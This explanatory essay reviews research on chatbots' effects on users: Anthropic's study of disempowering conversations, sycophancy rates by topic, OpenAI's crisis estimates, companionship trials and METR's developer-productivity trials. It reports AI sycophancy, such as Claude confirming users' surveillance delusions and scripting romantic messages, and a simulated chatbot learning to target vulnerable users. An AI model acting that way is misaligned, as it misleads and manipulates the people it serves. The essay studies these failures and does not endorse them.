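A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, agreeing with a doubtful medical self-diagnosis several times would count as moderate reality distortion potential, and confirming a delusion about a government plot as severe.

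The table shows how often each level occurred among all 1.5 million conversations, using the approximate figures in Anthropic's summary.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The 100 million is an assumption, and the rate could be quite different for another company's models and users. The same person could also account for several of the 76,000 conversations.

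Signs of actual harm were rarer. The classifier found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and actualized action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270. It found no actualized value judgment distortion. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since someone who comes to regret a message may never tell Claude. But a classifier can also mislabel ordinary disappointment as regret, so the true rates could be lower.

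The researchers had a model describe each flagged conversation, then grouped similar descriptions to find what the conversations had in common. Claude more often confirmed users' own theories, such as that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, than made up false information, which it rarely did. It replied to these theories with words like "CONFIRMED", and many of the conversations escalated as users added new claims after each confirmation. In other conversations, users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied them along with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

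Most of these users asked for what they got and seldom objected. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations where the user was more vulnerable or more dependent on Claude. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to use similar cues to decide which simulated users to encourage in harmful plans.

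### How coding lowers the average

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, but below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The rate for all conversations must lie between about 0.9%, the rate for action distortion potential alone, and about 1.9%, the sum of the rates for all three kinds. Someone asking for relationship advice was therefore at least four times as likely as the average user to have a conversation of this sort.

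The overall rate can also fall while the risk to these people grows. In the invented example below, a company starts with 100 conversations and gains 50 more, all about software, and its relationship advice gets worse.

| | Conversations before | Risky before | Conversations after | Risky after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 | 0.1% | 90 | 0.1% |
| Relationships | 5 | 8% | 5 | 10% |
| Everything else | 55 | 1% | 55 | 1% |
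| All | 100 | 0.99% | 150 | 0.76% |

The overall rate falls by almost a quarter, but the expected number of risky conversations rises from 0.99 to 1.14. A company that tracked only the overall rate would conclude that its chatbot had become safer.

Anthropic has broken down results by topic to decide what to fix. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

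Anthropic chose to work on relationships, where sycophancy was less common than in spirituality but there were many more conversations. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total, and 25% of them were sycophantic, compared with 9% overall, so they accounted for about a third of all sycophantic conversations (0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09). Anthropic wrote training scenarios based on the ways users push back when Claude disagrees with them, since sycophancy was twice as common in conversations with pushback (18%, compared with 9%). The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Other parts of its training had also changed, so the new scenarios may explain only part of the improvement.

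### Which harms the ratings caught

Sharma and colleagues could not study users' approval with the December sample, so they used conversations that users had chosen to rate. They ran the same classifier on 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. Users had given 79.8% of them a thumbs-up.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average for all three kinds. Approval was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when conversations showed signs of actualized action or value judgment distortion, often including regret.

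A harm can lower a thumbs rating only if the user notices it, connects it with the chatbot and still has a reason to rate the conversation. Someone who sends a message written by Claude and gets blocked an hour later may meet all three conditions. But if Claude falsely convinces a user that his colleagues are spying on him, he is likely to be grateful, because he thinks it told him the truth.

Asking him for the rating later might not help, because he may never find out the truth, unlike the buyers in the simulated online shop. Most of the users who had acted on a false belief still held it. Such a harm goes undetected unless someone else checks what the chatbot told the user. OpenAI has AI judges review ChatGPT conversations for failures, and reports that some of the failures they found seemed imperceptible to users.

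The ratings for the two kinds of actual harm differ partly because of how the researchers identified them. They recognised action distortion largely by expressions of regret, and a user who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is likely to give a thumbs-down. They recognised reality distortion partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. The ratings therefore confirm what these users had already written, but don't show how people rate harms they never mention.

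The result for value judgments is even weaker. While developing the classifier, the researchers found no real example of actualized value judgment distortion to check it against, so it may also flag other kinds of unhappy conversations.

Timing may partly explain the higher approval of merely risky conversations, although this result does not depend on anyone expressing regret. The share of thumbs-up rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later. Risky conversations also became more common over that period, especially after May 2025, so more of them came from months when ratings were higher overall. If they were twice as common from June 2025 onwards, timing alone would put their approval about one percentage point above the full-period average.

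Topic is a less likely explanation, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every topic. They could not tell how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Cheng and colleagues addressed part of this question in experiments that assigned replies at random, and participants still preferred the approving ones.

Nobody knows why risky conversations became more common among those that users rated. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or better models may have given people fewer coding errors to complain about, which would raise the share of personal conversations in the rated sample even if their number had not changed.

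### What a preference model rewards

These ratings matter more if a company trains on them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, would also reward disempowering ones. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then checked whether the replies the preference model scored highest were disempowering more often than the rest.

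Choosing by the preference model's score made little difference in either direction. The scores did not show the strong bias that the thumbs ratings suggest, but a developer could not rely on them to remove the problem.

Some examples also raise doubts about what counts as disempowering. In one, a user with a report due at five o'clock has not eaten, can't concentrate and asks the chatbot to "just decide". One reply tells the user to eat something immediately and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. The researchers' grader called the first disempowering, but many people would find it kinder.

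Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently depending on whether they included a phrase such as "you know best". A chatbot trained to score well with this grader might learn to add such phrases without giving users any more control.

### How often the classifier is wrong

To check the main classifier, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for disempowerment potential and four for conditions such as vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings matched the person's in 74% of the 350 cases and were within one level in 96%.

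Errors of one severity level greatly affect the count for the rarest category. Moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe, so if the classifier misclassified one in ten moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up about half of the severe total.

False positives are the other danger when looking for something rare. Suppose 0.076% of conversations have severe reality distortion potential, and a classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 760 correctly and 999 wrongly. Although it would classify about 99.9% of all conversations correctly, only 43% of its flags would be correct.

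The real classifier flagged only 0.076% of conversations in total, so it can't have made that many false flags. But a false-positive rate of 0.03% would make about 40% of its flags wrong. For 90% of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag at most about one conversation in 13,000. To confirm this from ordinary conversations, researchers would have to read about 40,000 of them without finding a false flag.

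Reading a few hundred flagged conversations would take much less work. Users who press a thumbs button share the full conversation with Anthropic, so the company could read these without breaking its privacy rules. The check used 50 such conversations, including extra ones that seemed severe, but 50 is too few to show how often the classifier is right about severe cases of each kind.

This problem affects the differences between topics less. If 8% of relationship conversations really have moderate or severe potential, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make only about 1% of the flags wrong. The actual error rate is probably higher for these conversations, because they are harder to judge than a request to fix code, but it would have to be very high to explain the gap between 8% and less than 1%.

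The classifier made at least one systematic mistake. One of the seven scales was meant to find users who treat Claude as an authority, for example by calling it "Master", but it also flagged conversations in which users demanded that Claude call them "Master". This was one of the more common patterns the scale flagged, and the researchers noticed it when they looked at the grouped descriptions.

A 2026 pilot gave outside researchers access to the same analysis tool. In an account of the pilot, Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Some questions that had worked for the researchers on a public set of chats gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

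The study also missed some cases. In a separate check, the first screening step threw out about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see a user who asks a small question every hour and gradually stops deciding anything alone, because each conversation might look harmless. Following the same users over time, or interviewing them, could reveal this pattern.

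### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave a different kind of estimate, the share of users and messages that show signs of a mental health crisis or of strong attachment to the chatbot. The last column of the table shows how many people those rates represent, based on the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week at the time. The Australian Psychological Society gives the same numbers for the first two rows.

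| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. The share of messages is smaller than the share of users in every row, because even someone in crisis sends many messages about other things. In the second row, the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the share of users does not.

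OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania and Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% measure different things. OpenAI counted users who seemed unwell, regardless of what ChatGPT told them. Many of them would have been unwell without a chatbot, so the figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead people, including those in good mental health.

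By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the 2025 rates, about 700,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer rates, and the old ones may no longer hold because both the users and the models have changed.

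The company warned in 2025 that small changes in how it measures such rare events could affect the results considerably. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the people who need help.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and promised to notify parents of dangerous conversations. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published that October, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but received no alerts.

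OpenAI objected that the alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests were probably over by then. Its reply appears in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced any alert. About a dozen accounts are too few to estimate how many cases the system misses, but repeating the tests on accounts linked several days earlier would show whether the delay explains the missing alerts.

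## A four-week trial of companionable AI

Sharma and colleagues examined Claude conversations one at a time, so they could not see how a person changed over weeks of use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed people for a month. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session with a model and were due to answer a follow-up survey about a month later.

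A third of the people in the main trial had already used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. How friendly a chatbot should be is therefore a question for ordinary assistants as well as apps sold as companions.

### Friendliness in measured doses

Kirk and colleagues wanted several versions of one model that differed only in how friendly they were. A friendly version made jokes, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and showed interest in getting to know the user. A reserved version was formal and impersonal.

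A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, processes them in many steps and converts the result back into words. The researchers trained an extra list of numbers, called a steering vector, for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies. Adding the vector partway through the processing made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. The researchers set the dose by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), 0.5 or 1 before adding it. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose steadily with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent.

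A steering vector is harder for users to override than a written instruction to be friendly, though the instruction would have been simpler. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, friendliness changed by about 4 points on a 10-point scale in models following written instructions, and by less than 0.25 points in models with the steering vector.

The friendlier versions were also more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

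The researchers randomly gave each participant one of the five versions. They also randomly assigned half the participants to talk about personal and emotional matters and the other half to debate British policy. Some versions could remember earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most results.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience, or taking pleasure in it, and wanting it, or feeling an urge to seek it out or continue it. The two usually occur together, but a gambler may still feel a strong urge to play a slot machine that stopped being fun months ago.

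Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation by asking people to rate how engaging and how likeable the model was from 0 to 100. They measured wanting mainly by asking each week whether people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

That question measures wanting imperfectly, because people can be sad when a good holiday ends without feeling any urge to book another. So the researchers also asked participants how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for the same pay.

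### A shrinking lead

The table compares the two friendly versions (0.5 and 1) with the two reserved ones (−0.5 and −1), in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Friendly versions' lead |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | 11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 |
| Helpful, whole month | 0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by the model | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
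| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

With each session, people found the friendly versions 0.17 points less engaging and the reserved versions 0.19 points more engaging, so the friendly versions' lead in engagingness shrank. Slightly more than half of that change came from people finding the reserved versions more engaging.

Sadness at parting rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model, so it may reflect the farewell more than a slowly growing attachment. Sadness rose faster with friendlier versions, but this difference was only just statistically significant. The evidence for the average six-point gap in sadness is much stronger.

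The goodbye test gave weaker support. 44% of participants chose to say goodbye, and they reported far more sadness than those who left without doing so. But people with friendly versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with reserved ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative about the model afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% of those who said goodbye to the other versions.

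People found the model most engaging at a friendliness dose of 0.5, where they were also saddest at parting and most interested in future companionship. At a dose of 1, they found it less engaging and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the friendliness of replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be friendlier, and the typical 2025 model was about as friendly as the trial's model at a dose of 0.28. A developer who made such a model slightly friendlier, and kept the change because users liked it, would bring it closer to the dose at which people became most attached.

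### What a one-session test would have chosen

If a company had compared a friendly version with a reserved one by asking people to rate a single conversation, the friendly version would have won by 11 points, and the company would probably have released it. By the twentieth conversation, the lead was only 4 points, so that test would have exaggerated its lasting advantage almost threefold.

The friendly version was still slightly ahead on engagingness at that point, so a company that cared only about that would have been right to pick it. But it would have been the wrong choice for a company that wanted to help its users over a month, because the friendly versions were no more helpful, did not improve people's health and left them sadder when the conversations ended. If the lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared in about two and a half more weeks, but nobody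 tested this.

The one-session test would have missed the effect of friendliness on wanting even if it had included a question about it, because that effect depends on repeated use. In the single-session trial, friendliness had no significant effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, whereas in the main trial it raised that interest by 5.8 points.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict between what people first choose and how it later affects them. After short chats with three chatbots, 54.6% of 500 people wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. In a separate three-week trial, people assigned to a sycophantic chatbot ended up about 0.2 points less satisfied, on a 7-point scale, with their real-life social interactions than people assigned to a neutral one.

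A company can't learn about these changes just by averaging its users' ratings every month. Imagine that 100 people start using a chatbot and all rate it 70. A month later, half have grown bored and stopped using it. The other half still rate it 70, so the average hasn't changed, even though those who left would now rate it 50. Kirk and colleagues largely avoided this problem by paying people to keep taking part, and 91% of those who had at least one conversation were still taking part at the end. But because participants were paid, the study can't show how many would have come back by choice.

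### Health after a month

The researchers used four established questionnaires, which covered depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness, and contact with family and friends. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health, then compared participants' scores at the end of the month, adjusting for their scores at the start.

The friendly and reserved versions led to the same emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average effect. The difference in social health was 0.04 and could easily have been due to chance.

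Friendly versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than reserved ones, but the improvement faded over the month. A slightly better mood for part of the day may be too little to change how someone has felt for weeks. Experience sampling would have shown whether the better mood lasted until the evening.

Topic mattered slightly more. People who talked about their personal lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy, even though they had liked their first conversations more. Topics were assigned at random, so the difference in topic caused this gap. But the personal conversations didn't necessarily do harm, because people who had them ended with about the same emotional health as people in the single-session trial, while those who debated policy did better than that group.

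That last comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. They also report a benefit from policy debates of 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. The estimate should be near the middle of the interval, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

The main trial showed that a friendly chatbot was no better for people's health than a reserved one. It had no group that went without AI, so it can't show whether either was better than no chatbot.

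### Experiments with other comparisons

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by a team from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell slightly, but so did time spent with other people. Because the trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, both changes could have come from the season or the holidays.

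In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, after adjusting for their starting levels. Nobody assigned people an amount of time to spend, so this is a correlation. A break-up during those weeks, for example, might make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found similar links between heavy use and signs of dependence in data from ordinary users. This suggests the pattern is common, but these data can't establish the cause either.

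Even the comparisons between voice and text are weaker than they look. Fang and colleagues found that voice users were very slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the expressive voice led people to talk for longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal times can therefore match a talkative text user with an average voice user, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

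In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning some to stop for two weeks and others for one day, and blocked access to more than 30 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

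This is causal evidence that ordinary chatbot use can make people slightly lonelier. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help. But everyone knew which group they were in, and people who expect a break from AI to improve their social life may report that it did.

The difference in loneliness was somewhat larger (0.16) two weeks after the break, but fewer people answered that survey. By then, 76% of the two-week group was still taking part, compared with 66% of the one-day group, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

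The results of Zhao and colleagues are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues. If a chatbot makes people lonelier because they ask it questions they would have asked a colleague, it may not matter much whether the chatbot is warm or formal.

How much a companion app appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews one experiment in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly assigned person, though the human pairs had first met briefly face to face. A company could truthfully advertise the first result even if its app replaced conversations that would have helped users more.

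### Surveys of companion users

These experiments lasted a month at most, and many participants would never have chosen an AI companion. Surveys can reach people who did choose one and follow them for longer, but can't show what would have happened to those people without one.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to keep doing so. Heavy users at the second survey also had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person.

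The researchers suggest that the chatbots displaced human contact, which lowered well-being. Their data fit that explanation, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with well-being. A person who became depressed during the year might see friends less and use chatbots more, and the results would look the same. Use at the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The link was indirect, appearing only through use at the second survey, and it was small.

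Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can recover what happened to the heavy users who did not return.

Gallup's November 2026 survey was much larger, covering about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that these people were lonelier. The large sample makes the size of this difference more certain, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explains both.

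Almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland. Some of that gap may come from differences in how people use rating scales.

Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to a summary from the maker of a well-being app (Moen, 2026, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*), greater use predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. If both are true, a one-time survey will overstate how much loneliness chatbots cause, because it also counts people who were already lonely.

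### People helped and people harmed

An average effect of zero on health could result from gains and losses that cancel out, as in Kallus's example of clicks. For instance, the average would be zero if the friendly versions had improved emotional health by 0.3 standard deviations for a tenth of users, worsened it by the same amount for another tenth, and had no effect on the rest.

Researchers could look for this by checking whether scores were more spread out among people with friendly versions. But in this example, the spread would grow by less than 1%. With about 800 people in each group, chance would typically make the spreads differ by 3% or 4%, so the trial could not have detected it. The trial could also have missed a one-sided harm. If friendliness had lowered the emotional health of 5% of users by half a standard deviation and had not affected anyone else, the average would have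 dropped by 0.025 standard deviations, well within the confidence interval.

Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's ratings of liking and wanting rose or fell over the month and sorted people into four groups.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.0% as showing early signs of dependency, because they wanted the model more while liking it less. Friendly versions made this pattern more common, with one additional case for every 23 people who had a friendly version instead of a reserved one. There was one additional case for every 11 people who discussed their personal lives with a friendly version, compared with people who debated policy with a reserved one. These figures and the reported odds ratios imply that the pattern rose from about 21% to 25% in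 the first comparison and from about 18% to 27% in the second.

Most people in this group would therefore probably have shown the pattern with a reserved model too. The sorting also doesn't account for how much anyone changed, so a person whose liking fell by a single point counts the same as one who came to dislike the model. Since average liking fell for friendly versions and rose for reserved ones, we would expect more people with friendly versions in the bottom row. The 23.0% shows that people had different reactions that weren't visible in the average, but it is not an estimate of how many became dependent. The main text of the paper also doesn't report whether this group's health got worse, which would be the most useful thing to know about them.

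Other studies hint at who benefits. When Zhao and colleagues asked people how their social lives had changed during two weeks without AI, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but the size of the drop did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who avoid their own emotions tended to end up lonelier, but the researchers tested many traits and present this only as a possibility for later studies to examine.

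*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of an app built to support well-being, in which university students' loneliness fell faster with the app than without it. The trial found no significant differences between demographic groups or between students with better and worse mental health at the start. That is mildly reassuring, although a trial large enough to detect an average effect is often too small to detect a difference between subgroups.

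*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, describes how the same systems left some users better off and others worse off. Interviews can show that both outcomes occur, but not how common each is.

Researchers could recruit several hundred people who are already very lonely or who are attached to a chatbot, and randomly assign some of them to a less friendly version. At the rate OpenAI reported in 2025, a general sample of 2,028 people would include only one or two with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

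## Software developers' sense of how much AI speeds their work

When a programmer says that an AI tool saves time, researchers can check by timing the work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers in their trial believed that AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower.

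### The early-2025 trial

The 16 participants were experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The researchers paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

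Listing the jobs before the coin flip matters because AI can lead programmers to write longer code or split one job into several, so the number of lines or finished jobs can rise without more work getting done.

The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated a 20% cut. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

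A task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 minutes without it, by the trial's estimate. A developer who thought AI had cut the time by 20% would have guessed 149 minutes without it.

Because there were so few developers, the estimate of the slowdown is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger, because a 20% saving is far outside that range. They could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59), and the 19% slowdown was calculated from times they recorded.

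The slowdown does not apply to all programming. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 96 Google engineers in which AI cut the time spent on a complex task by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. The tools, code and task differed from those in the study that found a slowdown.

### Why developers misjudged AI's effect

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code so well that they had little to gain from help. The projects averaged more than a million lines, and the tools could not draw on people's unwritten knowledge of them. The tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions.

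The fifth cause was over-optimism about AI. When the coin flip allowed developers to use AI, they could still choose to work without it, so anyone who realised it was slowing them down could have stopped. The trial was too small to measure how much each cause contributed. Some of the extra time may also have gone into more thorough work, since developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed. But those who said their tasks had grown showed less of a slowdown, so more thorough work probably does not explain the slowdown.

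The developers failed to notice the 19% difference, which is easy to miss among tasks that vary as much as theirs did. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, which lasted from minutes to hours, and did each task only once. With nothing to contradict their forecasts, they may have repeated them.

AI may also have made the work feel shorter. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, reading the results, waiting or doing nothing. Some said the work took less effort with AI. If two easy hours feel shorter than an hour and three-quarters of hard work, a developer could sincerely report saving time when they had not. This would fit the finding that people give little weight to an episode's length when they remember how it felt, but the trial did not test this explanation.

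Developers who say the work felt easier are probably right, since nobody else is in a better position to know. But to say how much time AI saved, they have to estimate how long the same task would have taken without it, which nobody observed. The Instagram survey avoided this problem by asking people about things that had happened to them.

Engineers distinguish between liking a tool and saving time with it. In a survey for *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, although around 60% reported it saved them less than an hour. More than 100 said it saved them over two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied. The hours are the engineers' own estimates, so the survey is better evidence of how they felt about Copilot than of how much time it saved.

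*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports on coding assistants and found that positive effects were more common in studies of what developers perceived than in objective or statistically tested results. Some survey questions also can't distinguish harm from no effect. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean either that nothing changed or that the tool made things worse.

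### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can do a programming job largely on their own. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and cut the pay to $50 an hour. The table shows how AI changed the time tasks took.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
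| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the new data showed that AI had gone from slowing the ten returning developers down to speeding them up. But in a February update, METR (2026) judged the data unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

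Another developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving out even a few such tasks can greatly distort a trial's result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.6 with AI, and one that takes 20 by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 88.4, a saving of about 20%. If the developer submits only the first nine tasks, the trial will show a saving of 4%.

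That developer's figure of 20 hours is a guess about work that never took place, and the same kind of estimate proved wrong in the first trial. The withheld tasks therefore show where developers expected AI to help, but the actual time saved could be less than they thought.

Developers' expectations were somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, estimates a time saving of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If the same pattern held for the tasks developers withheld from the trial, the trial understated the benefit. Nobody can tell by how much, because the data cover only tasks that developers were willing to risk doing without AI.

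Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Based partly on interviews, METR concluded that AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but it considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

### Threefold speed in the 2026 survey

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI.

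Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on different work when AI makes some tasks faster. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would take 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the job, that week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without it (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). This person could truthfully report working almost four times as fast, but if hardly anyone needed the website, the week's work would be worth little more than before.

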